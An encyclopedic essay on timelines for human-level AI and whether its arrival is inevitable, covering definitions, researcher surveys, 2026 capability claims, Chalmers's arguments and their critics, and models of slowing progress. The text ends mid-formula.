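# Hardware-based timelines for human-level AI and the argument that its arrival is inevitable

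## Stating the claims and what counts as human-level AI

Human-level AI is a machine that can do the intellectual work an average human can. Researchers have argued since the 1950s about whether anyone will build one, and when. Two claims recur, and people often make them together. The *eventual-arrival claim* is that people will build human-level AI at some time if technological progress continues. A *hardware-based timeline* gives a date for its arrival. The forecaster picks a *hardware benchmark*, an amount of computing power usually drawn from biology, such as that of the human brain, and works out when computers will reach it. Muehlhauser, who reviewed the field in 2016 for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, called this the most common way to derive a date for human-level AI from a trend.

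Neither claim implies the other. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argued that human-level AI will come within centuries unless disaster, lack of will or active prevention stops it, and he put the chance of it before 2100 at over one-half. Yet he rejected dates drawn from hardware because he thought the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms. An engineer could instead accept a hardware-based timeline and reject the eventual-arrival claim. Suppose she expects computers to match the brain in 2035 and, on that ground, gives human-level AI a 60% chance by 2045. She also suspects that if abundant hardware has not produced it by then, some obstacle that nobody understands will block it permanently, so her probability never exceeds 70%, however long progress continues.

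### Units of computing power

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as multiplying 3.7 by 0.2, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. The graphics processor in a recent smartphone runs at roughly 10¹² FLOP/s. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that companies used to train many of the AI models of 2023 and 2024, runs at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at the low precision that AI work allows. That is three orders of magnitude (factors of ten) faster than the phone.

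Older forecasts, including those of the roboticist Hans Moravec, use MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. The VAX-11/780, a minicomputer of the late 1970s, was the usual reference for 1 MIPS. An instruction can be an addition, a comparison or fetching a number from memory, so there is no fixed rate for converting MIPS into FLOP/s.

*Running compute* is the speed, in FLOP/s, that a finished system needs to operate. *Training compute* is the total number of operations, in FLOP, needed to produce it. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion adjustable numbers, and each word-fragment it writes takes about two operations per number, or 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP. At ten fragments a second, its running compute is therefore 3.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s, about what a few phones can perform. Training it took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which would occupy a single H100 at full speed for about ten years. A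 common mistake is to compare a speed with a total, such as a brain's FLOP/s with a training run's FLOP, without saying how long the brain runs.

With a fixed growth rate, orders of magnitude can be converted into years. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, a thousandfold increase takes ten doublings, or twenty years. A tenfold error in the benchmark moves the date by six to seven years.

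### Definitions of human-level AI

Chalmers counted a machine as human-level if it is at least as intelligent as an average human. For the purposes of his argument, he measured intelligence wholly by behaviour, so whether the machine is conscious does not matter. The definition is natural, but it leaves unclear how to score a machine that is brilliant at some things and poor at others.

Forecasters have mostly defined human-level AI in terms of paid work, because its results can at least be checked. Muehlhauser's definition requires a machine to handle 95% of the occupations on the official US list, perform each as well as the median-skilled person paid to do it, need no more than six months of training, and cost no more than 10,000 times as much as that person. He stressed that these conditions could be changed for other purposes. Someone worried about jobs might ask about 70% of occupations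 at human cost. If the concern is losing control of AI, one might ask only about a few occupations, such as AI research and computer security, but require the skill of a 90th-percentile worker and allow any price.

The surveys of AI researchers use stricter wording. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, using two definitions. "High-level machine intelligence" exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Full automation of labor" exists when, for every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. For both definitions, respondents had to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and exclude work for which being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as jury service. A 2019 survey, described in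 *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), used a less demanding definition, under which machines must collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Lowering the requirement from "every" task to 90% makes a large difference, because the last tasks to be automated are by definition the hardest.

Industry usually uses the term "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. In the RAND research organisation's study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) define it mainly as the ability to do "most economically valuable work" at or above human level, close to the wording of OpenAI's founding charter. They concede that this leaves unclear which tasks qualify and how much "most" is. They also distinguish a capability's existence, perhaps only inside the company that developed it, from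 its wide deployment and its measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right.

### How far the definition moves the date

The 2023 survey is the clearest demonstration. Grace and colleagues combined the answers into these dates:

| Definition | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% chance by (2022 survey) |
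|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Full automation of labor | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

The two 50% dates are 69 years apart, although the definitions describe nearly the same situation. An occupation consists of many tasks, or one complex task, so machines that outperform people at every task should be able to take over every occupation at once or soon after. The first survey in the series, in 2016, also had a large gap. Its 50% date for high-level machine intelligence was about 45 years away, while its date for full automation of labor was 122 years away, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

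Grace and colleagues do not know why the questions about tasks and occupations got different answers. One possible cause is that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Another is that only the question about occupations came after questions about particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson, AI researcher), which may have made people more cautious. Respondents may also have pictured physical labour for only one of the questions, or taken "automation" to mean adoption, despite the instructions. Sarma and colleagues also treat automation as adoption when they describe full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment, a requirement the survey's wording excludes.

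The form of the question affects the forecast even when the definition stays the same. Sarma and colleagues put the effect at 10 to 15 years, and in the 2023 survey it was slightly larger. Half the respondents to that survey named the year by which they would give high-level machine intelligence a 10%, 50% or 90% chance, and their combined 50% date was around 2040. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, and their combined 50% date was around 2057. The familiar "2047" comes from giving both forms equal weight, and nobody knows which form is more accurate.

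The survey has also aged. The same researchers expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems. Three years later, *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), lists among AI's results a proof from OpenAI that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. This doesn't mean that every date in the survey is too late by the same proportion, and the estimate of 17 years before AI can wire a new house may still prove right, but 2047 is best read as opinion from the autumn of 2023.

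### Where AI stands in December 2026

On a strict reading, AI has nearly met Chalmers's standard of the average human. It already meets that standard for most intellectual work that can be fully specified at the start, often by a wide margin. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems that almost no average human could begin. OpenAI also reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at roughly 40 minutes a task. AI has more difficulty with work that unfolds over weeks, where a person picks up unwritten context along the way. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* described the same pattern in autumn 2025, in a test spanning 44 occupations. Models came close to experts when the brief contained everything they needed, but did less well when they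 had to work out what a client wanted.

AI has not yet met RAND's standard, though the gap is shrinking fast. The most direct evidence is the Remote Labor Index, for which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI gave AI systems 240 real freelance projects and had professionals judge whether the results matched the freelancer's. The projects had taken people 29 hours on average. In October 2025 the best system completed 2.5% of them acceptably (Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*). On 10 November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 41.3%, according to a Dutch news report (Welingelichte Kringen, 2026, *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?*). That is still less than half, and the sample favours AI because it leaves out manual work, conversations with the client and assignments that last for months.

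Trials on ordinary office work support the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for an employee. Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI handling far shorter pieces of real research than benchmark results suggest. He was criticising measurements by the evaluation group METR, whose own *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The most likely reading of all this evidence seems to be that AI is improving rapidly but performs below the level the benchmarks imply.

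High-level machine intelligence covers every task, so machines that can't do even one kind of work don't meet the definition. Physical work is the obvious candidate for such a gap. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. That is a steep rise, but success in simulation is still a long way from performing surgery or wiring a house.

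Full automation of labor is not yet possible either. AI researcher, one of the four jobs in the survey, is perhaps the job AI companies have tried hardest to automate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) summarised an 11-week METR investigation which found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year before, mostly because of AI, though human researchers still directed the work.

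### Whether human-level AI is already here

Some people hold that human-level AI has already arrived. The most careful case is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a commentary in *Nature* by two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist. It notes that people infer a colleague's general intelligence from what the colleague can do, without inspecting the brain, and ask for more evidence as the claim grows. Johnson, in a summary for the University of California, sets out the commentary's three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert performance, which covers olympiad gold medals, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The top tier is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve. The commentary concludes that current language models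 meet the lower two, and that requiring the top one would hold machines to a standard most people fail. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes its call for "fair comparisons" free of bias towards the human form of intelligence.

Company leaders have been less exact. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of GPT-6 Astra that he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that neither man named a definition or a test, and that no test is generally accepted. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, under the standard set-up, and 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning between moves. The organisation behind the puzzles had warned that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. AGI Society also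 pointed out that a different, internal OpenAI model found the Navier–Stokes proof; abilities spread over several systems do not amount to one general system. Huang had also set a modest standard earlier in the year. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026), he counted as AGI an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, but gave 100,000 such agents no chance of building Nvidia.

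The best-known critic is the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. He answered Huang's September statement with a list of ten very different tasks, drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, of which a machine should complete at least eight. It is fair to require that breadth. His older argument is that language models are flawed imitators and that the gains from making them larger have begun to fade. That is hard to reconcile with a year in which the best score on real freelance projects rose sixteenfold.

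Much of this disagreement is about definitions. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, observed that the meaning of "AGI" has shifted since it was a technical term. Ethan Mollick, a management scholar quoted in Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, settled on "jagged AGI" for a system that is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Chen and colleagues are right by their own standard, and the Navier–Stokes proof has since brought AI into their top tier. RAND's definition, unlike theirs, requires a machine to be able to do most jobs, which no system can yet do. A claim that human-level AI is here, or that it is decades away, can be judged only once the definition is stated.

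### The steps of the assessment

After choosing a definition, one can ask whether human-level AI is possible at all, then whether continued progress makes it certain and whether people could prevent it. Predicting the date requires estimating the computing power of the brain and the amount needed for training, projecting how much will be available, and allowing for better software. A near-term prediction is best judged only after turning these estimates into a range of dates and comparing past hardware forecasts with what happened.

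## Checking that human-level AI is possible

The claim that human-level AI will eventually arrive requires it to be possible in two senses. No law of nature can rule it out, and people must be able to obtain the knowledge, materials and time to build it. It is physically possible to reconstruct a burnt letter from its ash and smoke, but nobody could ever gather the information needed. Several critics of the claim dispute only that human-level AI is possible in the second sense.

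Chalmers set out the two best-known arguments that human-level AI is possible in 2010. Both support his claim that it will arrive within centuries unless what he calls a defeater, such as a disaster, prevents it. He wrote them as numbered premises so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false.

### The emulation argument

An emulation is a simulation of the brain's internal processes that is detailed enough to reproduce roughly how a person behaves. The argument has three premises:

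1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be human-level AI.

Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways. Every other organ of the body appears to be one, and nothing in biology or physics suggests that the brain is an exception. Anyone who rejects the premise would have to believe that something non-physical affects what the brain does. Chalmers thinks this may be the most important remaining objection. He has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is not physical, but he sees little evidence that anything non-physical affects behaviour in a way that a simulation could not copy. He doesn't consider the matter entirely settled.

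Given Chalmers's behavioural standard of intelligence, the third premise is close to true by definition.

The remaining premise, the second, is the weakest. Chalmers derives it partly from physics, arguing that computers can simulate microscopic processes as closely as one likes and that simulating those processes would emulate any machine. This shows only that emulation is physically possible. He thinks people will manage it because scientists keep improving their understanding of biological machines and have met no obvious limit. In a reply to critics two years later, Chalmers offered a timetable. He expected good simulations of individual cells and their connections by 2100, and allowed another century for whatever else inside the brain matters to intelligence and a further century for the body and its surroundings. He admitted that these were seat-of-the-pants estimates.

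Several critics in that exchange attacked the first two premises together. In his *Introduction* to the symposium, Awret (2012) reports that the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield considers the brain non-computational, and that Francis Heylighen, who studies complex systems, considers it inseparable from its environment. Chalmers replied to Heylighen that one could simulate the environment too, or give the AI a robot body and company. Doing so would take more work, but that isn't a reason to think human-level AI is impossible.

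### The evolution argument

The second argument is shorter:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, people can produce human-level AI before long.

Chalmers suggests adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, so that nobody can accept the first while crediting evolution's success to supernatural help. The argument for the second premise is that engineers should be faster than evolution, which tried variations with no foresight or goal. Engineers can look ahead, copy what works and drop a bad design before building it.

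The second premise is again the weak one. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years and involved organisms across the whole planet. The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky objected that such a complex process may be impossible to reproduce artificially. Chalmers replied that nobody has to reproduce it, since any process that results in an intelligent system would be enough.

Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a harder problem, an observation selection effect. Suppose intelligence evolves on one suitable planet in a thousand, or only one in a trillion. In a large enough universe it evolves somewhere in either case, and anyone who asks how often it evolves will find that it evolved on their own planet, so they can't infer from this which figure is right. If it is one in a trillion, human intelligence was extraordinarily lucky, and engineers who imitate evolution should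 expect to fail.

Shulman and Bostrom tried to rescue the argument in two ways. One uses the *self-indication assumption*, the principle that people should treat their own existence as evidence for theories on which more observers exist. In the example, the first figure gives a billion times as many intelligent species as the second, so someone who started out undecided would become almost certain of the first. Awret traces this reasoning to the Sleeping Beauty paradox. An experimenter wakes a sleeper once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory in between, and asks her on waking how likely heads is. People who answer one-third, because tails produces more awakenings, reason the same way. Chalmers is fairly sympathetic to the principle, but it remains controversial. Its opponents find it hard to accept that the odds could shift a billionfold on no evidence except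 one's own existence.

The other way is to look at species whose intelligence evolved separately from ours. Octopuses are clever, and their last common ancestor with humans was a simple animal that lived more than 500 million years ago. People can ask the question only because intelligence evolved in their own lineage, but their existence didn't depend on it evolving in octopuses too, so the selection effect doesn't explain octopus intelligence away. Octopuses are therefore good evidence that memory and problem-solving are fairly easy to evolve. They are weaker evidence about language and science, which no octopus has, so the last steps to human intelligence could still have depended on luck.

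Because of these doubts, Chalmers relied mainly on emulation and gave the evolution argument a secondary role. Progress in AI has since strengthened the case. Training a neural network resembles evolution in that repeated small adjustments produce skills nobody designed, and today's systems already do most intellectual work that can be fully specified at the start. This evidence avoids the selection effect because people would still have been here to see the result if training had produced none of these skills.

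### Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that people can do something no computer can, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument. It starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. For any consistent set of axioms and rules for arithmetic that a computer could apply, some true statement about numbers cannot be proved from that set.

Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) lays out the argument sympathetically. Suppose a program M captures everything a human mathematician can prove. Gödel's method then gives a sentence, G(M), that is true but that M cannot prove. The mathematician can see that G(M) is true, so she can do something M cannot, which contradicts the supposition. Since M could have been any program, no program is equivalent to her mind.

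The argument requires the mathematician to see that G(M) is true, and the usual reply is that she can't. Gödel's method shows only that G(M) is true if M is consistent, meaning that M never proves a contradiction, and M can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that G(M) is true, she must also know that M is consistent. She may not know this, because a program equivalent to her entire mathematical ability would be enormous, she might not recognise it as a description of herself, and mathematicians do sometimes contradict themselves.

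Chalmers also thinks that the argument fails, but his main reply in 2010 works even if the argument succeeds. Penrose accepts that the brain is a physical mechanism but thinks that it relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. If he is right, engineers could still build devices that use those processes, and these could count as human-level AI because the definition doesn't require a conventional computer. The definition also sets a much lower bar than Lucas and Penrose do, since an accountant or a surgeon can have human-level intelligence without ever having heard of a Gödel sentence.

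### Rules and understanding

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1972 that people don't think by applying explicit rules to symbols, and that computers that follow such rules will never match them. Chalmers replied that the brain might then be another kind of mechanism, such as a network of simple units with no rules written into it, and that engineers can build those too. The leading AI systems of 2026 are such networks, called neural networks, and they acquire their skills by adjusting billions of numbers. Dreyfus looks largely right about the rule-based programs of his day, but his argument doesn't apply to other ways of building AI.

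The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block raised a different kind of objection, that a machine could behave exactly like a person and still have no mind. Searle imagined a man in a closed room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding a word. Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation and looks up the right one. Chalmers believes that a system which copied the brain's internal organisation, as well as its behaviour, would have understanding too. But the argument doesn't depend on this, because his standard is behavioural, and a machine that designs drugs or wins lawsuits changes the world whether or not it understands what it is doing.

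This reply supports a narrower conclusion, and provides no information about whether AI can suffer or deserves rights. This limitation matters little for forecasting, because the definitions based on paid work and completed tasks are already behavioural.

### Whether anyone could obtain the model

The most recent argument that human-level AI is impossible comes from Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They describe themselves as strict materialists and agree that a computer could simulate a brain if someone supplied the equations and the starting state. They deny that anyone can supply them, because a brain contains roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings. They argue that computers run algorithms, which implement models, so more computing power doesn't help without an adequate model.

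The difficulty of tracking every particle in a brain would be a decisive objection if an emulation had to do so, but Chalmers's definition asks only for approximately the same behaviour. People stay intelligent while their molecules are replaced and their temperature drifts, which suggests that most of the microscopic detail doesn't matter. Landgrebe and Smith point out that intoxication and psychiatric illness impair the brain by disturbing only part of it. That is evidence that some details matter a great deal, but it doesn't show that 10²⁶ of them do.

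Landgrebe and Smith's other argument is about learning from data. A process is *ergodic* if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability each round. The average across players grows by 5% a round, while a typical player loses about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, players who started with $100 have about $13,000 on average, but the typical player has about 50 cents. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human behaviour and its environment are non-ergodic in a deeper way, because they have no stable pattern to sample. Success on past data therefore never guarantees success on future data, in their view.

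They are right that there is no guarantee. But people also learn from a limited past and face a changing world, and a human-level machine only has to cope as well as they do. Landgrebe and Smith attribute AI's high test scores largely to leaked answers and badly built tests, and for some tests they have good evidence. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on one popular programming benchmark in February 2026, after finding serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems it had audited. But leaked answers cannot explain an AI's proof of a theorem that nobody had proved before.

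### The claim that learning is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that human thought is a form of computation and that a human-like program could therefore exist, but they offer a mathematical proof that nobody can find such a program by learning from data in a realistic amount of time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. Dr Ingenia can draw examples from a distribution D, which consists of pairs: a situation *s* and something a person might do in it, *b*. Strings of 0s and 1s encode both, and *n* is the maximum length of a situation. The data contain no errors, and Dr Ingenia may use any learning method, present or future. The task, called AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than a fixed limit K, that satisfies

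Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ contains those that a person might show in situation *s*. If 10 of 1,000 behaviours are human-like, a random choice succeeds 1% of the time, and the program has to beat that by a margin ε(n). The margin can be tiny, provided that it shrinks no faster than one divided by some fixed power of *n*. Dr Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, only with a probability that meets the same condition.

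The proof shows by reduction that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem known to be hard. In Perfect-vs-Chance, someone can sample pairs (x, y), where y is 0 or 1, knows that one of two things is true, and must find out which. Either an efficient program of limited length always predicts y from x, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin.

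Suppose Dr Ingenia has a fast learning method. We could treat x as the situation and y as the behaviour, run the method many times, test each program on fresh samples and keep the best. If a perfect predictor exists, the method will almost certainly have found a program that beats chance. If none exists, no program it finds can beat chance. This procedure would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so if that is impossible, there can be no fast learning method.

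The hardness result comes from Hirahara (2022), who proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* that learning efficient programs is NP-hard under randomised reductions. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A fast method for learning programs would therefore give a fast method, using random numbers, for solving every problem in NP. Van Rooij and colleagues must assume that no such method exists, which complexity theorists write as NP ⊄ BPP. Guerzhoy (2026), a computer scientist, notes in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that this assumption is widely believed but unproven. As of December 2026, nobody has proved or refuted it.

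Even with the assumption granted, the theorem supports a weaker conclusion than the paper draws, which is that scaling up to situations of human complexity would take astronomical resources and that AI built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to resemble a human mind. The assumption rules out only methods whose running time is bounded by a fixed power of *n*, and running times that exceed this bound vary enormously. At *n* = 1,000, a method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰¹, which is infeasible. A method that takes *n* to the power log₂*n* steps also exceeds the bound but needs only about 10³⁰, a few million times the operations used to train GPT-3. The theorem describes how running time grows with *n* but doesn't give it for any particular *n*, including whichever *n* would describe human life.

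### Guerzhoy's objection

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a more basic fault in the proof. D is defined as the distribution of human behaviour in the description of the problem, but the proof treats it as any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. The reduction works only if Dr Ingenia's method can learn every such distribution, including ones that resemble no human behaviour. A method that could learn only human behaviour would be no use for solving Perfect-vs-Chance, so the proof does not show that such a method is impossible.

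Guerzhoy shows the problem with the proof by replacing "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs sorted by what they show. With no other changes, the proof then implies that no computer can feasibly learn to label the photographs, but neural networks learned to do so in 2012. The same proof would also rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones, which is trivial.

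A learning problem that is hard in the worst case is not necessarily hard in a particular case. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure. A person's chess moves, for instance, obey the rules of chess. Learning methods can exploit structure, as the networks that succeeded on ImageNet exploited regularities in natural images. Researchers believe some distributions are unlearnable, such as the outputs of the scrambling functions used in cryptography, but nobody has shown that ordinary human behaviour contains anything similar.

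The proof might be repaired by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including the unlearnable ones, but Guerzhoy doubts that they can do this in their heads, because working memory is limited. With pen and paper they can do more, but then the intermediate steps can go into the training data and may make learning easier. A sound proof would also need a precise mathematical definition of "human-like", which nobody has. He doesn't claim to have proved the opposite, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved human-level AI is inevitable.

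His objection appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. Van Rooij and Guest have kept to their position, and they cite the theorem again in a 2026 article on combining psychology with AI. Radboud University quoted van Rooij, in connection with that article, as warning researchers against treating AI as a "cheat code". Guerzhoy's criticism seems decisive against the proof as it stands. A repaired version would still concern *human-like* behaviour learned from examples of human behaviour. Human-level AI needs to do the work people do, but it can do it in an unhuman way, as chess programs do. An emulation would also use information from brain scans, which Dr Ingenia doesn't have.

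Guerzhoy's 2026 paper connects the dispute to evolution, a physical process that produced creatures that use language. If producing them is computationally intractable, then either the usual assumptions of complexity theory are false, or something extremely improbable happened on Earth and people notice it only because of a selection effect. Guerzhoy would sooner doubt the assumptions. The dilemma is less strict than he suggests, because evolution had to succeed only once, with brains of a limited size, and complexity theory doesn't determine how hard a single case is.

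### From physics to human effort

The emulation argument makes a strong case that human-level AI is physically possible. Its first premise has broad scientific support, and the objections from Gödel, Dreyfus, Searle and Block either fail or concern something other than what a physical device can do. Neither of Chalmers's arguments establishes that people can create human-level AI. Both rely on the expectation that future science and engineering will make this achievable, and the best support for that expectation now comes from existing AI systems.

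Suppose someone is 97% sure that human-level work requires nothing beyond physical mechanism and, if so, 75% sure that people could eventually emulate a brain. Based on emulation alone, the probability that human-level AI is possible is then 0.97 × 0.75, or about 73%. Now suppose they also think that, if emulation proved out of reach, another method, such as machine learning, would have an 80% chance of success. The chance that every method fails, given that mechanism is enough, drops to 0.25 × 0.20, or 5%, and the total probability rises to 0.97 × 0.95, or about 92%.

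Both routes depend on physical mechanism being enough, so they are not wholly independent, and combining 73% with 80% to get 95% would be a mistake. For the same reason, adding more routes cannot raise the total above 97%. The 80% is the figure most open to argument, and it is probably too low given how much intellectual work machine learning already does.

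## Checking whether continued progress makes it certain

Many possible things never happen, so the claim that people will eventually build human-level AI requires more than the premise that they could. The extra premise is usually some version of the idea that, given enough time, people build every technology they can.

### Bostrom's completion conjecture

Bostrom (2007) put this idea most carefully in *The Future of Humanity*, calling it the *technological completion conjecture*. The conjecture is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", then "all important basic capabilities ...".

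He compares research to pouring sand into a large box whose volume represents everything technology could make possible. How people pour determines where the piles form first, but the box fills up if they keep pouring. A capability that nobody prioritises still arrives eventually, either because other work leads to it or because general advances make it easy enough to need very little effort.

Bostrom points out that the conjecture is not true by definition and could fail in two ways. A technology might be consistent with physics but so difficult that no amount of effort would ever produce it. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even as other research continues. Around 1960, for example, American engineers designed a spacecraft driven by nuclear explosions, and nobody has built one. The conjecture sets no deadline, so this example doesn't refute it, but it does show what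 a counterexample would look like.

Summaries of the conjecture sometimes omit his qualifications. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Technological completion conjecture* originally kept the phrase "important basic capabilities", but an editor later changed it to all capabilities that the laws of physics allow. In that form the conjecture is almost certainly false, because physics allows countless useless machines that nobody will ever design.

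Bostrom also asks people who doubt that some technology will ever exist to consider whether their scepticism is "really about ultimate feasibility or merely about timescales". If a technology is hard to develop, does that mean people won't have it in 50 years, in 200, or in 10,000? In a shorter version of the essay, Bostrom adds the condition that humanity avoids an existential catastrophe. The question is good because many people who call human-level AI impossible turn out to mean that it is a long way off.

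Bostrom argues that needing a long series of feasible steps can only delay a technology. Blocking it permanently would take a different kind of difficulty, such as the need for an enormously complex system that tolerates no errors and that nobody could build by trial and error or test in parts. The difficulty would also have to block every route to the technology. Bostrom was writing about a wider transformation of human life, to which AI is one route among several, but his reasoning also applies to AI itself. Such a barrier looks unlikely for AI, because machine learning works by trial and error.

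### Harris's argument that any progress is enough

The neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris (2016) gave a simpler, popular version of the argument in *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*. He asked a TED audience to imagine two doors. Behind one, machines permanently stop improving, which he thought would take something like a nuclear war or an asteroid impact. Behind the other, people keep improving them until the machines are smarter than their makers. Harris argued that the speed doesn't matter because "any progress is enough to get us into the end zone", though he included the proviso "unless we are interrupted". NPR Illinois' *Sam Harris* (2017), which introduced the talk to radio listeners, called superhuman AI "not a question of if but when" and left out the proviso.

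Harris names three assumptions: intelligence is information processing in physical systems, people will keep improving their machines, and humans are nowhere near the peak of intelligence. The third matters for superintelligence, his main subject, but not for human-level AI. The inference depends mostly on the second assumption, which is ambiguous. Machines can improve every year by becoming cheaper or using less electricity, without getting closer to doing a lawyer's job. Even improvement in the right direction can stop short of human level, a case that Harris's two doors don't include.

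### Gains that shrink

Suppose we measure AI's ability from its present level and put human level 25 points higher. The next decade adds 10 points, the one after it 5, then 2.5, and so on. AI gets better in every decade for ever, but the total never exceeds 20. If the first gain is *a* and each later gain is *r* times the one before, with *r* between 0 and 1, the total approaches

a / (1 − r)

which here is 10 / (1 − 0.5) = 20. Chalmers uses the same sequence, in percentages, when he asks whether machines that already surpass people could go on designing smarter successors. Compounded, gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on add up to about 21%.

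Progress can keep slowing down without having a ceiling. Suppose the gain in each decade is 10 divided by the number of the decade, which gives 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on. These gains also shrink towards zero, but their total passes 25 points in the seventh decade and would eventually pass any threshold, although reaching 100 points would take about 12,000 decades. Only one of the two sequences ever reaches human level, but after three decades they stand at 17.5 and 18.3, and nobody measuring something as vague as intelligence could tell them apart.

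A trend therefore can't settle the matter unless we also know what is producing it. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci made this objection on his blog, Rationally Speaking (2009), after hearing Chalmers speak in New York. One of his readers gave the example of racing cyclists, who have been getting faster for a century. Extrapolating their speeds along a suitably drawn curve would have them eventually break the sound barrier. Pigliucci also thought that AI had made little progress after decades of work. That is no longer true, but his point about trends doesn't depend on it.

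The computer scientist Drew McDermott raised the problem of shrinking gains, again about machines designing their successors. Chalmers replied that his argument stipulates a minimum size for each step. With a minimum step δ, reaching any threshold T takes at most about T/δ steps, so 25 points at 0.1 a step would take 250 steps. That answers the mathematical objection, but Chalmers acknowledged that the minimum is a premise that needs its own defence. Harris needs a similar premise, and "any progress" doesn't provide one. Bostrom's box of sand example includes one, because he imagines people pouring steadily. The box might never fill if each bucket held half as much as the last.

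Whether shrinking gains matter also depends on how far AI is from human level. If human level were 15 points away instead of 25, the first sequence would reach it in two decades. The recent jump in scores on real freelance projects suggests that progress is not slowing yet. That makes a ceiling just below human level less likely but doesn't rule one out.

### Adding up the yearly chances

One can also treat the arrival of human-level AI as an event that might happen in any year. Its *hazard rate* is the chance that it happens in a given year if it has not happened before. With a constant hazard rate *h*, the probability that it has happened within *t* years is

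P(t) = 1 − (1 − h)ᵗ

At 2% a year, the probability within a century is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%, and it approaches 100% over longer periods. To this extent, the idea that anything possible happens eventually is correct.

It fails if the hazard rate falls quickly enough. The rate might fall because researchers try the most promising ideas first, or because funders lose interest. Each year of failure is also evidence that the problem is harder than it looked. For a changing rate, the formula is

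P(t) = 1 − e^(−H(t))

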